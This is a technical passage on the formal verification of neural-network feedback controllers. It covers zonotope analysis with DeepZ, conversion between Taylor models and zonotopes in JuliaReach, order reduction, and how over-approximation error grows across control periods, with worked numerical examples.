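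This reasoning fails if the variables don't match. Athavale and colleagues compare two runs of one network on slightly different inputs, and both runs must use the same column for the same variable. Otherwise, their bound on the difference between the runs would be no tighter than the bound from subtracting the two output sets.

*RINO*, by Goubault and Putot, applies the idea to the closed loop. It uses the same kind of linear expression for the network and the plant, so relations between state and input carry over from one to the other. It supports only networks with differentiable activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh.

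### The cost of a pass

Computing WG for a layer with n inputs and m neurons takes m × n × q multiplications if the zonotope has q generators. Finding the ranges and applying the bands takes on the order of m × q more operations. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) gives the number of operations for a whole network as O(n_max² q κ), where n_max is the number of neurons in the widest layer and κ is the number of layers. Here q is at most the number of inputs plus the number of neurons in the network.

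The worst case, in which every hidden neuron is unstable, looks like this for four of the controllers that Schilling and colleagues analyse. The counts assume that the zonotope starts with one generator per state variable. TORA is an oscillator with a rotating actuator.

| Controller | Hidden layers | Generators added | Multiplications by weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 500 | 500 | 512,000 |
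| TORA | 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 3,112,000 |
| Airplane | 100, 100, 20 | 220 | 1,586,000 |
| Cruise control | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 92,000 |

The unicycle's network has the most neurons but needs only a sixth as many multiplications as TORA's. Its 500 new generators appear after the single hidden layer, and the verifier multiplies them only by the small output matrix. In the TORA network, each hidden layer after the first also transforms the generators from earlier layers. For hidden layers of equal width, doubling the depth therefore roughly quadruples the number of multiplications in a pass.

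These numbers are small for a computer. Even the unicycle's 24 boxes over 50 control periods need only 1,200 passes, or about 600 million multiplications. Singh and colleagues used DeepZ to verify a much larger network, an image classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons, in an average of 133 seconds per image. Verifiers can limit the growth in generators by order reduction, although *RAZeR* (2026) notes that stronger reduction usually gives looser results.

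### What controls precision

Wider input sets give wider ranges at every neuron, which makes more neurons unstable and widens the error bands of those that already are. For a range [−r, r], the ReLU error μ is r/4, so halving the range halves the error but leaves their ratio unchanged. The error disappears only when the range no longer contains zero. For smooth activation functions, the error shrinks faster than the range even while the range contains zero. With tanh, narrowing the range from [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1] reduces the error from 0.342 to 0.00066. Splitting can help a ReLU network a lot because a neuron with range [−1, 1], when split at zero, is stable in both halves and its analysis is exact.

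Singh and colleagues tested how input width affects verification of a handwritten-digit classifier with 34,688 hidden neurons, trained to be easy to verify. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, DeepZ proved 97 percent of the images safe. The share fell to 79 percent for changes of up to 0.2 and to 37 percent for 0.3, while the average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds because more neurons were unstable. Some of the failures may occur because the larger changes really alter an image's class, rather than because of the bands.

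Depth matters because the approximation error from one layer becomes part of the input to the next. For example, in ReLU(ReLU(x)) with x in [−1, 1], the second ReLU changes nothing because its input is never negative. But DeepZ encloses the output of the first ReLU as 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25, which has the range [−0.5, 1], so it treats the second ReLU as unstable too and returns 0.333x + 0.333 ± 0.333. The second layer increases the error by a third and reduces the coefficient of x by a third, even though it leaves the function unchanged.

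*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) shows how such errors build up when a verifier repeatedly sends a zonotope through a network, using each output as the next input. The networks had eight layers and modelled a tank system and a pendulum. Raising the maximum zonotope order from 20 to 200 made the sets after 20 steps about ten times smaller, but there was little change between 100 and 200. Above order 100, most of the remaining looseness must come from the activation functions rather than from order reduction.

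The slope of each band also affects precision, and the best slope depends on what the verifier does with the output. In the two-neuron example, a slope of 0 encloses each neuron as 1 ± 1. The output becomes ε₁ − ε₂, which has the same range [−2, 2] as before but no longer depends on x₂, so the bound on x₂ − N(x) is [−3, 3]. A slope of 1 gives the output 2x₂ + ε₁ − ε₂, and the bound on x₂ − N(x) is again [−3, 3].

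The slope that gives the smallest area doesn't always give the tightest output bounds. For example, x − ReLU(x) has the range [−1, 0] when x is in [−1, 3]. DeepZ's slope of 0.75 gives [−1, 0.75], while a slope of 1 gives [−1, 0]. DeepZ sets each slope from that neuron's range alone, so it can't account for how the neuron's output is used later. Singh and colleagues considered minimizing the volume of the whole output zonotope, but they judged that this would take too much computation. It would also prevent DeepZ from treating the neurons one at a time.

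Schilling and colleagues found the zonotope analysis relatively coarse for both TORA and the unicycle, and had to split the initial set in each case.

### Other analyses for the same step

The package ClosedLoopReachability takes the plant and controller algorithms as separate arguments, so a user can replace DeepZ. JuliaReach's *ForwardAlgorithms* lists several alternatives, including AI2, an earlier method that works with zonotopes, boxes or polytopes. For an unstable neuron, AI2 splits the set at zero, applies ReLU to both parts and encloses the results in one set. The zonotope version returns a zonotope, like DeepZ, but Singh and colleagues found it slower and much less precise than DeepZ on a network with 610 hidden neurons. The box version returns only an interval for each input to the plant.

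JuliaReach also offers polynomial zonotopes, in which products of symbolic variables can scale the generators. The default method fits a quadratic function to each activation function, using ten sample points. The resulting set can follow curved relations that an ordinary zonotope must cover with error terms. According to Schilling and colleagues, polynomial zonotopes are as expressive as Taylor models.

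A star set is like a zonotope, but its symbolic variables must also satisfy linear inequalities. For an unstable ReLU, the inequalities can describe the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which has half the area of DeepZ's band. The tighter shape takes more computation, because the verifier has to solve optimization problems to find exact ranges. An exact version instead splits the set at each unstable neuron, and the number of sets can double each time. The plant analysis would have to enclose the resulting star set or sets in a form that its integrator accepts. The tool NNV uses star sets for the network, and Schilling and colleagues report that it still loses dependencies when it switches to its plant analysis, so a tighter output set doesn't restore the link between the network's output and the plant's state.

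CROWN, a family of methods that propagate linear bounds, directly gives a lower and an upper bound on each network output as linear functions of the network's inputs. In the two-neuron example, the DeepZ expression implies bounds of this kind, x₂ − 1 ≤ N(x) ≤ x₂ + 1. Because these bounds are polynomials of degree 1 in the state, a verifier can combine them with Taylor models. However, CROWN bounds each output separately, so it doesn't track when two outputs depend on the same activation error. A zonotope preserves this dependence if the verifier keeps the shared columns.

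## Converting between Taylor models and zonotopes

In every control period, the verifier converts the Taylor model of the state to a zonotope for DeepZ, then converts DeepZ's output zonotope back to a Taylor model. The first conversion loses precision because a zonotope can't represent the nonlinear terms of the state's polynomials exactly, so the verifier has to enclose them. The second loses precision because the output zonotope can have hundreds of generators, while the integrator works with only a few symbolic variables.

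### From Taylor model to zonotope

Schilling and colleagues split the Taylor model's vector of polynomials into three parts:

p(s) = b + As + q(s).

Here b contains the constants, A contains the coefficients of the linear terms, and q contains all terms of degree two or more. Each symbolic variable ranges over [−1, 1], so b + As is exactly the zonotope with centre b and the columns of A as generators. Interval arithmetic gives a range for q in each coordinate, and the verifier adds the remainder to it. The midpoint of the resulting interval shifts the centre, and half its width becomes a generator along that coordinate's axis.

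Their example has two polynomials and a remainder of zero:

p₁ = 1.7 − 0.5s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 0.6s₁²

p₂ = 1.2 + 0.3s₁ + 0.8s₂ + 0.6s₂²

Since s₁² lies in [0, 1], the term 0.6s₁² lies in [0, 0.6], which is 0.3 ± 0.3. The same holds for 0.6s₂². The centre therefore moves from (1.7, 1.2) to (2, 1.5), and the box has a radius of 0.3 in both directions. The generators are:

| | s₁ | s₂ | Box, first axis | Box, second axis |
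|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second coordinate | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

This is the zonotope from the opening section, with an area of 4.84. If we evaluate both polynomials with interval arithmetic instead, we get its bounding box, with an area of 6.72.

The zonotope still contains points that the Taylor model does not. The first coordinate never falls below 1.196 in the Taylor model, but it reaches 0.8 in the zonotope. The term 0.6s₁² is smallest at s₁ = 0 and the term −0.5s₁ is smallest at s₁ = 1, but the conversion allows both minima at once. The upper limit of 3.2 is exact because both terms are largest at s₁ = −1.

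The exact ranges of the two coordinates form the box [1.196, 3.2] × [0.633, 2.9]. Its area is 4.54, slightly less than the zonotope's. However, the box contains points outside the zonotope, such as the corner (3.2, 2.9). The relation between the coordinates matters because the network's neurons add and subtract them.

The conversion preserves a relation between two coordinates only if that relation appears in their linear terms. JuliaReach's *Overapproximation*, a documentation page on set conversions, has an example with the polynomials 1 + x₁² − x₂ and 1 + x₁ + x₂³ + 3x₁⁴, where x₁ lies in [0, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Both polynomials grow with x₁, so large values of one tend to occur with large values of the other. But their linear terms, −x₂ and x₁, share no variable, so the resulting zonotope is a box.

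### How the loss shrinks with the set

If we halve the domain of a symbolic variable around zero, its linear terms halve, its quadratic terms fall to a quarter and its cubic terms to an eighth. For the example above, suppose that both variables range over [−h, h]. The first coordinate then varies as follows:

| h | Linear part | Box radius | Box as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
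| 1/2 | ±0.45 | 0.075 | 14% |
| 1/4 | ±0.225 | 0.019 | 8% |
| 1/10 | ±0.09 | 0.003 | 3% |

Splitting has a similar effect. Cutting the range of each variable in half at zero gives four smaller Taylor models, each with a box radius of 0.075. Part of each quadratic term also becomes linear, because a short piece of a parabola is close to a straight line. The four zonotopes have a total area of 3.47, and the true set is no larger than that, so the single zonotope, with area 4.84, is at least 39 percent too large.

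The ReLU error in the network, by contrast, shrinks only in proportion to the input range, so the network analysis tends to add more error than the conversion when the sets are narrow.

The conversion error can be very small, as in the unicycle example. The unicycle's initial position x varies by ±0.025, its heading θ by ±0.005 and its speed v by ±0.005. If the control inputs were zero, its position after the first control period of 0.2 seconds would be x + 0.2v cos θ. The linear terms vary by ±0.027, and the box enclosing the quadratic terms has a radius of about 0.000005, so the conversion would add about one part in five thousand to the width. This fraction can grow later if the sets become wider.

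### Tighter enclosures of the nonlinear terms

Several refinements can shrink the box. The simplest is to treat s² as a square rather than as a product of two unrelated factors. *JSoC 2019* (Deshmukh, 2019), a blog post about an early version of the conversion for JuliaReach, bounds t² for t in [−3, 1] by [−3, 9]. The lower limit comes from multiplying −3 by 1, although t can't have both values at once. The current version gives the exact range, [0, 9].

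The computed range also depends on whether the verifier rescales the variables before or after it separates the linear terms. JuliaReach's documentation converts 0.9 + 3t + t² with a remainder of ±0.5, again for t in [−3, 1]. It bounds t² first and then rescales t to [−1, 1], which gives the range [−8.6, 13.4]. If we first substitute t = −1 + 2s, the polynomial becomes −1.1 + 2s + 4s², and the conversion gives [−3.6, 5.4]. The true range is [−1.85, 5.4].

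Rescaling first isn't always better. In the example with x₁⁴, it recovers a linear relation between the coordinates, but it also expands x₁⁴ into several terms that interval arithmetic bounds separately, and the area rises from about 2,990 to 3,940. In the closed loop, the symbolic variables already range over [−1, 1], so no rescaling is needed.

For odd powers, the verifier can move part of the term into the linear part. Interval arithmetic bounds s³ by ±1, but s³ lies within 0.25 of 0.75s for every s in [−1, 1]. Using this line reduces the box radius from 1 to 0.25 and preserves most of the dependence on s. This does not help with squares, because the conversion already uses the constant 0.5, and no linear function is closer to s² on [−1, 1].

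The box also loses the correlation between coordinates that share a nonlinear term. If two coordinates both contain the term 0.6s₁², the box gives each its own error of ±0.3, so their difference can vary by ±0.6, although the two terms cancel exactly. A single generator (0.3, 0.3) would preserve the cancellation. DeepZ accepts any zonotope, so the verifier could use one generator for each nonlinear term instead of one for each coordinate. For the airplane, with 12 state and 6 input variables, this would mean up to 171 generators for the quadratic terms.

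A verifier can also apply the connecting function p2c to the Taylor model before the conversion. Schilling and colleagues suggest this when p2c isn't affine, but it can also help when it is. For example, if the network receives only the difference between two coordinates, the nonlinear terms they share cancel in the polynomials and don't add to the box.

Deshmukh calls the zonotope for a quadratic polynomial a poor enclosure and proposes a polytope instead. To compute the polytope, a verifier would choose many directions and solve an optimization problem for each to find how far the Taylor model extends. DeepZ can't take a general polytope as input, so this approach would need a different network analysis.

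### From zonotope to Taylor model

A zonotope is a Taylor model of degree 1 if every generator gets its own symbolic variable. This conversion loses no precision, but the integrator then has to work with all these variables.

For a plant with four state variables and an output zonotope that adds 100 generators, a full polynomial in all the variables can have the following number of terms:

| Symbolic variables | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
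|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| 104 | 105 | 5,565 | 198,485 |

The next pass through the network would add another 100 variables, and after 50 control periods there could be 5,000. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) gives an example with 20 variables and degree 10, where there are 30,045,015 possible terms. The paper's representation stores only the terms that occur, which helps if few of them do.

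The integrator that Schilling and colleagues use avoids this growth by having one symbolic variable for each state or input variable, so a controller with m outputs adds only m variables. This is enough for a zonotope of order 1, which has m generators, but more generators can produce shapes that a linear expression in m variables cannot represent. For example, a linear expression in two variables turns a square into a parallelogram, while three generators in different directions span a hexagon. According to Schilling and colleagues, who rely on a result by Kochdumper and Althoff, zonotopes of order above 1 generally have no exact conversion.

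A simple solution is to enclose the outputs in a box. Each output then becomes a constant polynomial cⱼ with a remainder of ±rⱼ, where rⱼ is the box's radius in dimension j. The result is a Taylor model of order 0, which is how Althoff, Grebenyuk and Kochdumper (2018) describe interval arithmetic in *Implementation of Taylor models in CORA 2018*. The conversion needs no variables, but it discards every relation between the outputs. Schilling and colleagues note that the error would quickly explode if a verifier did this in every control period.

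### Structured zonotopes

The remainder of a Taylor model is a box, and a box is itself a zonotope with one generator along each axis. Schilling and colleagues use this to represent more generators than there are variables. They define a structured zonotope as one with the generator matrix [M D], where M is a square block and D is a diagonal block. The conversion puts M into the polynomial and D into the remainder:

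pⱼ(s) = cⱼ + Mⱼ₁s₁ + … + Mⱼₘsₘ, with remainder ±|Dⱼⱼ|.

The example zonotope has this structure, so it converts exactly:

p₁ = 2 − 0.5s₁ + 0.4s₂ ± 0.3

p₂ = 1.5 + 0.3s₁ + 0.8s₂ ± 0.3

Four generators become two variables and two remainder intervals. The generators (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3) can go into the remainder because each affects only one coordinate. A third slanted generator, such as (0.2, 0.2), could not, because the remainder intervals can't represent dependence between the two coordinates.

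Converting this Taylor model back to a zonotope gives the original zonotope, because the polynomials have no nonlinear terms to enclose. The linear coefficients go back into M and the remainder goes back into D. A verifier can therefore convert back and forth any number of times without enlarging the set.

Converting a Taylor model to a zonotope and back is exact only if the model's polynomials are linear. In the example, the term 0.6s₁² has become 0.3 ± 0.3, and the new Taylor model does not connect the ±0.3 to s₁. The set is also larger, as the comparison of areas showed.

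### Reducing the network's output

DeepZ's output rarely has the form [M D], since each unstable neuron can add a generator in any direction. Schilling and colleagues bring it into this form by order reduction, with a method that Girard (2005) introduced in *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes*. As Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff describe in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, the method scores each generator by the sum of its absolute entries minus the largest of them, keeps the generators with the highest scores, and encloses the others in a box. With two outputs, the score is the smaller absolute entry. A generator along an axis scores zero, because a box can replace it without adding any points.

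Take a zonotope for two outputs, u₁ and u₂, with five generators:

| Generator | Score | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | keep |
| (0.4, 1) | 0.4 | keep |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.1 | box |
| (0.1, −0.2) | 0.1 | box |
| (0, 0.2) | 0 | box |

A structured zonotope in two dimensions has room for two slanted generators, so the method keeps the top two and covers the other three with a box. The box's radius is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4 in the first direction and 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5 in the second. The resulting M has columns (1, 0.5) and (0.4, 1), and D has entries 0.4 and 0.5.

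The range of each output stays the same, because the box adds up the same absolute values, but the bounds on combinations of the outputs can become looser. For example, u₁ − u₂ varies by ±1.8 in the original zonotope and by ±2 after the reduction.

Kopetzki and colleagues compare several ways to reduce a zonotope to order 1, which in two dimensions is a parallelogram. A parallelogram needs no remainder at all, because its two generators fit into the two variables. One method tries pairs of the zonotope's own generators as side directions, stretches the sides until everything fits and keeps the smallest result. If we use the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.4, 1), the results compare as follows:

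| Enclosure | Area | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ − u₂ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original zonotope | 7.88 | ±1.8 | ±2 | ±1.8 | |
| Girard's method, order 2 | 9.2 | ±1.8 | ±2 | ±2 | ±0.4 and ±0.5 |
| Parallelogram | 8.58 | ±2.3 | ±2.45 | ±1.8 | none |
| Box | 14.4 | ±1.8 | ±2 | ±3.8 | ±1.8 and ±2 |

The parallelogram has a smaller area than the structured zonotope but a wider range for each output. Which one gives tighter state bounds depends on how the plant combines its inputs.

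Girard's method can lose much more when the output has many small generators. Suppose there are 100, all close to (0.01, 0.01) but no two exactly parallel, so the two outputs are almost equal for every state. The method keeps two generators and encloses the other 98 in a box with a radius of about 0.98 in each direction. The result allows u₁ = 0.98 together with u₂ = −0.98, so it loses almost all of the relation between the outputs. This example is constructed, but a wide hidden layer could produce something similar, because the unicycle's network can add up to 500 generators and the method can keep only two of them.

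A parallelogram with one long side along (1, 1) would enclose these outputs closely. Kopetzki and colleagues find such directions by principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which the generators vary most. They recommend this method as robust, though it doesn't always give the tightest enclosure. Their search over the zonotope's own generators takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, but a controller rarely has many outputs. For two outputs, one variant of the search considers only the ten longest generators, so it tries 45 pairs.

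### Controllers with a single output

The networks for TORA, cruise control and the single pendulum have one output, so their output zonotope is an interval, however many generators it has. For the two-neuron network from the previous section, this interval is [−2, 2]. Order reduction adds no points to an interval, and converting it to a Taylor model is exact.

The verifier can still write this interval as u = 2s with no remainder, as a remainder of ±2 with no variable, or as s ± 1. Girard's method doesn't favour any of these, because it gives every one-dimensional generator a score of zero. All three describe the same set of inputs, but they can lead to different sets of states.

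For a plant with position x and speed v, where x' = v and v' = u, one second of constant input gives speed v₀ + u and position x₀ + v₀ + u/2. If u = 2s, the new speed contains 2s and the new position contains s. Then x − v/2 correctly doesn't depend on s, because u cancels. If the verifier instead puts u into the remainder, the position has an error of ±1 and the speed a separate error of ±2, so x − v/2 varies by an extra ±2. For x + v/2, both methods give the same range, because the effects of u add up.

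The same tradeoff applies to any number of outputs. Variables preserve relations and allow cancellation, but they make every polynomial longer. The remainder takes almost no storage, but it can only grow or shrink as an interval. Kochdumper and Althoff build this choice into polynomial zonotopes, which have one kind of factor for exact but computationally demanding operations and another for fast operations that often overapproximate.

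Neither representation restores the input's dependence on the state. In u = 2s, s is a new symbolic variable with no recorded relation to x₂, even if the real output depends mostly on x₂. The next section describes the effect of joining such an input with the state.

### What changes when orderQ is 1

All the JuliaReach settings that Sasaki and colleagues report for the 2026 competition use orderQ = 1, although the default is 2. The polynomials are then at most linear in the symbolic variables. They still contain powers of time up to the third or fifth, but time has a fixed value at the sampling instant, so the state that the verifier converts has the form b + As plus a remainder.

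For such a state, the conversion to a zonotope is exact because there are no nonlinear terms to enclose. The tighter bounds described above would therefore make no difference. With one symbolic variable for each state variable, the Taylor model is another way to write a structured zonotope. The remaining issues at the interface are the order reduction of the network's output and the missing link between output and state.

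The curvature of the plant's reachable sets still causes error, because with a degree-1 model the integrator has to put every quadratic term into the remainder during the control period instead of leaving it for the conversion at the end. For the plant x' = −x² from the section on flowpipes, with a step of 0.1 seconds, the degree-2 Taylor model has the term −0.00075s² and a remainder of ±0.000044, so its zonotope has a box radius of about 0.00042. The degree-1 model has a remainder of ±0.00162, which becomes the box radius directly and is almost four times as large.

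Part of the difference comes from where each method places the centre. Ábrahám's (2015) lecture slides, *Modeling and Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, enclose the exponential function on [−1, 1] by 1 + x ± 0.8 at order 1 and by 1 + x + x²/2 ± 0.3 at order 2. If we convert the order-2 model, x²/2 becomes 0.25 ± 0.25 and the result is 1.25 + x ± 0.55, which is also linear but tighter than the order-1 model. The quadratic term is never negative, and the conversion moves the centre to the middle of its range, while the order-1 model covers the term with an interval symmetric around zero.

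If a control period takes several integration steps, a degree-2 model keeps the quadratic terms through all of them and loses them only in the conversion to a zonotope at the end. A degree-1 model adds a new remainder in each step, and later steps can enlarge earlier ones. It also puts products of state and input into the remainder, so the plant analysis no longer captures how the effect of an input depends on the state.

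In return, the polynomials are short, and additional variables add far fewer terms. In the example with four state variables and 100 extra generators, a degree-1 polynomial has 105 terms, compared with 198,485 at degree 3. An integrator that accepts more symbolic variables than state variables could therefore keep many of the output's generators with a moderate amount of computation, although it would still have to limit how many accumulate over the control periods.

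For some benchmarks, the dropped terms probably matter little. JuliaReach splits the initial set of the unicycle into three parts along the position x and seven along the heading. Since x doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the plant's equations, it enters the plant's solution only linearly, and splitting it can help only the network analysis. The TORA results suggest the same. The plant's only nonlinear term is 0.1 sin(x₃), but for the ReLU controller JuliaReach also splits the other three variables, giving 240 boxes. It needs no splitting for the sigmoid and tanh controllers, though those problems also start from smaller initial sets.

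The double pendulum is a less clear case. Its equations contain sines, cosines and squared speeds, and every state variable starts in an interval 0.3 wide, so the quadratic terms are larger. JuliaReach needs 72 boxes to verify one of the pendulum's controllers. A degree-2 model might need fewer, but each polynomial would have up to 28 terms instead of 7. Sasaki and colleagues report no run with orderQ = 2, so their results don't show which choice is better.

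## The full algorithm and the growth of error over control periods

Algorithm 1 in Schilling and colleagues' paper combines the plant analysis, the network analysis and the two conversions in a loop, with one pass per control period. Each pass starts with a Taylor model Tx that encloses the plant's possible states at one sampling instant and ends with a Taylor model for the next. The step that joins the new input to the state largely determines how fast these enclosures grow.

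### One pass through the loop

The example plant is x' = x + u, with the controller u = −2x, a control period of 0.1 seconds and initial states in [−1, 1]. Without the controller, the state would move away from zero, and the controller pushes it back. A network with one linear layer can compute u = −2x, so DeepZ adds no error. The table leaves out the integrator's small remainder.

| Line | Step | Result in the first period |
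|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the initial set as a Taylor model Tx | x = s₁ |
| 3 | Convert Tx to a zonotope and apply p2c | centre 0, generator 1 |
| 4 | Propagate the zonotope through the network and apply c2p | centre 0, generator −2 |
| 5 | Convert the output zonotope to a Taylor model Tu | u = −2s₂ |
| 6 | Merge Tx and Tu | x = s₁, u = −2s₂ |
| 7 | Integrate the plant for one control period | x(t) = eᵗs₁ − 2(eᵗ − 1)s₂ |
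| 8 | Evaluate the result at the end of the period | x = 1.105s₁ − 0.210s₂, u = −2s₂ |
| 9 | Keep only the state variables, which gives the next Tx | x = 1.105s₁ − 0.210s₂ |

The loop starts at line 2 and repeats lines 3 to 9 until the time horizon. Line 8 of the published pseudocode uses kτ, the start of the period, but the next pass needs the state at the end, (k+1)τ. If the horizon is not a whole number of control periods, the verifier runs the loop once more with a shorter integration time.

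The real state after the first period is 0.895 times the initial state, so it lies within ±0.895. The computed Tx allows ±1.316, because s₁ and s₂ can take any values in [−1, 1] independently.

### Why the result is sound

The result is sound if, at the start of every period, Tx contains the current state of every trajectory that began in X₀. Line 1 ensures this for the first period by converting X₀ exactly or enclosing it. For later periods, suppose Tx contains the state x of some trajectory at a sampling instant, and let u be the input the real controller returns for x.

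The zonotope in line 3 contains p2c(x), because the conversion can add points but never removes any. The network analysis encloses the output for every point in its input set, so the zonotope after line 4 contains u. Reducing this zonotope's order and converting it to Tu also never remove points, so Tu contains u. Since Tx and Tu have different symbolic variables, the merged model contains every combination of a state in Tx and an input in Tu, including the real pair (x, u).

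The integrator encloses all solutions that start in the merged model, so its reach set contains this trajectory throughout the control period. A safety check therefore also covers the time between sampling instants. Evaluating the reach set at the end of the period gives a Taylor model that contains the trajectory's new state, and removing the input variables leaves that state in the set. The same argument then applies to the next period.

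### What the two analyses must provide

The network analysis must take a zonotope and return a zonotope that contains all outputs. The plant analysis must take a Taylor model and a time span and return a Taylor-model reach set. The method of Schilling and colleagues needs no access to the internal steps of either analysis, but both must return the complete set. An integrator that returned only a box for each time step would lose the polynomials that the next period needs. A network verifier that returned only output ranges would lose the relations between the outputs.

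The algorithm is easy to adapt because it works with any sound analysis that has the right input and output formats. It can therefore handle any plant and network that these analyses support. However, the interface does not pass on how the network's output depends on the state, which DeepZ tracks while it runs.

Simply chaining tools together passes sets between them in the same way, but with less care about what each exchange loses. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) reviews several such methods, including NNV, which uses CORA for the plant. Clavière and colleagues combine validated simulation, which encloses the plant's trajectories, with network verifiers such as DeepPoly. Trapiello and colleagues say these methods break dependencies each time they switch tools.

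Schilling and colleagues also describe boxing as the typical way to pass a set in another format to a Taylor-model integrator, but they don't say that NNV or Clavière and colleagues box the state. Boxing the state would enlarge a rotating set in every control period, just as it doubled the area of the oscillator's square with each eighth of a turn. Algorithm 1 avoids this because it never rebuilds the state from the zonotope.

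### Which relations survive the merge

The algorithm preserves relations among the states best, because it passes the zonotope from line 3 only to the network and uses the original Tx in the merge in line 6. The error from enclosing curved terms in a zonotope therefore affects the state only indirectly, by widening the computed input range. If the integrator keeps quadratic terms, the state's curved relations also carry over to the next period. Schilling and colleagues present updating only the inputs and keeping the rest of the Taylor model as one of their two main ideas.

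Relations among the inputs survive except where order reduction has moved generators into the remainder.

The printed algorithm loses the link between input and state. Tu has its own domain, [−1, 1]ᵐ, and the paper justifies the merge by stating that Tx does not depend on the inputs. The merged model then has separate groups of variables for the state and the input, as in the table. Trapiello and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a method that fits this description, in which zonotopes with n × 2n generator matrices connect the two analyses. They say it retains first-order dependencies in the conversions but breaks the dependence between the network's input and output.

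It remains unclear which variable represents the next input. After the first period, Tx in the example is 1.105s₁ − 0.210s₂, which still contains the variable s₂ of the old input, so the next input can't safely use s₂ again. For example, suppose the plant is x' = u with a control period of one second, initial states in [−1, 1] and a controller whose output stays in [−1, 1]. Suppose also that the controller returns 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 2. A trajectory that starts at 1 reaches 2, and its next input is −1. The computed state after one period is s₁ + s₂, which equals 2 only if s₂ = 1. If the verifier also used s₂ for the second input, it would pair x = 2 with u = 1 and miss the real pair.

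An implementation has at least three sound ways to handle the old variable:

- It can add a new variable in every period, which is exact but makes the polynomials longer each time.
- It can move the old input's terms into the remainder, which keeps the polynomials short but loses relations among states that the old input affected.
- It can enclose the whole state set in a new model with one variable per state, which can preserve the main linear relations but may lose curved ones.

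The choice affects precision when a plant has several state variables. For example, in the oscillator x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ + u, an input in [−1, 1] during one eighth of a turn changes x₁ by up to 0.29 and x₂ by up to 0.71. After another eighth of a turn, the input's effect on x₂ is at most 0.29, because the contributions from x₁ and x₂ partly cancel. If the verifier has moved these contributions into separate remainder intervals, they can't cancel, and the bound on the effect is 0.71.

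Schilling and colleagues say that their approach preserves most dependencies between control cycles, but they don't show how the old input variables are removed from Tx. JuliaReach's *Solvers*, a documentation page for ClosedLoopReachability, lists TaylorModelReconstructor as the default method for the interface between plant and controller but doesn't describe what it does. It is therefore unclear from these two sources how the software performs the merge. The printed algorithm supports only the weaker reading, in which input and state are not linked. For a plant with one state variable, every option gives the same interval of states.

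### How fast the error grows

For one-variable plants, the effect of the missing link has a simple formula. Let the plant be x' = ax + u and the controller u = −Kx. With a constant input, the state after one control period is

x(τ) = αx(0) + βu, where α = e^(aτ) and β = (e^(aτ) − 1)/a.

When a = 0, β = τ. An analysis that keeps the link between u and x(0) substitutes u = −Kx(0) and gets x(τ) = (α − βK)x(0), so it multiplies the width of the set by the true factor, |α − βK|. An analysis without the link adds the ranges of αx(0) and βu, so its factor is α + β|K|.

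*Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) makes the same point for linear plants with several variables, where bounding the state and input terms separately and adding the two sets gives a conservative result.

With a control period of 0.1 seconds, the factors and the widths after ten periods, as multiples of the initial width, are:

| Plant | Controller | Factor with link | Factor without link | Width after ten periods, with link | Width after ten periods, without link |
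|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x' = x + u | u = −2x | 0.895 | 1.316 | 0.33 | 15.5 |
| x' = −x + u | u = −0.5x | 0.857 | 0.952 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| x' = −x + u | u = −x | 0.810 | 1 | 0.12 | 1 |
| x' = −x + u | u = −5x | 0.429 | 1.381 | 0.0002 | 25.2 |

The true set shrinks in all four cases. Without the link, the computed set shrinks only in the second row, where the plant returns to zero on its own and the controller acts weakly.

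The general condition follows from the formula. The computed set contracts if α + β|K| < 1, that is, if β|K| < 1 − α. For negative a, β equals (1 − α)/|a|, so the condition becomes

|K| < |a|.

The control period cancels out. If a is zero or positive, α is at least 1, so the set can't contract unless the verifier keeps the link. Without the link, the verifier has to allow for an input of the right size that pushes in the wrong direction, and the set contracts only if the plant's damping is stronger than that push. The controllers that most need verification are often those whose plant would be unstable without them. For such a plant, like x' = x + u, the unlinked sets always grow.

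For a = −1 and a control period of 0.1 seconds, the real loop is stable for every feedback gain K between −1 and about 20, while the unlinked analysis contracts only for K between −1 and 1.

The control period doesn't affect whether the set contracts, but an unlinked set grows faster when the period is shorter. For x' = x + u with u = −2x, the set after one second is 8.7 times its initial width with a control period of 0.5 seconds, 15.5 times with 0.1 seconds and 19.5 times with 0.01 seconds. This happens because the verifier can again pair a state with the wrong input in each new period. Dividing a control period into shorter integration steps doesn't have this effect, because the input and its variable stay the same within the period.

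Keeping the link doesn't guarantee contraction either, because the network analysis adds its own error. If the state ranges over ±r and the analysis returns u = −2x ± εr for the first plant in the table, the factor becomes 0.895 + 0.105ε, which is below 1 only if ε < 1. The error band must therefore be less than half as wide as the input's true range of ±2r.

These formulas also assume that the controller's output grows in proportion to the state. Many networks end in a function such as tanh, which limits the output. If the controller u = −5x in the last row could return only values between −2 and 2, the unlinked enclosure would level off at ±2 instead of growing without limit. If the plant has no damping, the enclosure can still grow under a bounded input, but only at a limited rate. In TORA, the arm's angular speed obeys x₄' = u, and the documented controller with tanh output keeps u between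 −11 and 11, so each 0.5-second period can widen the range of x₄ by at most 5.5 on either side.

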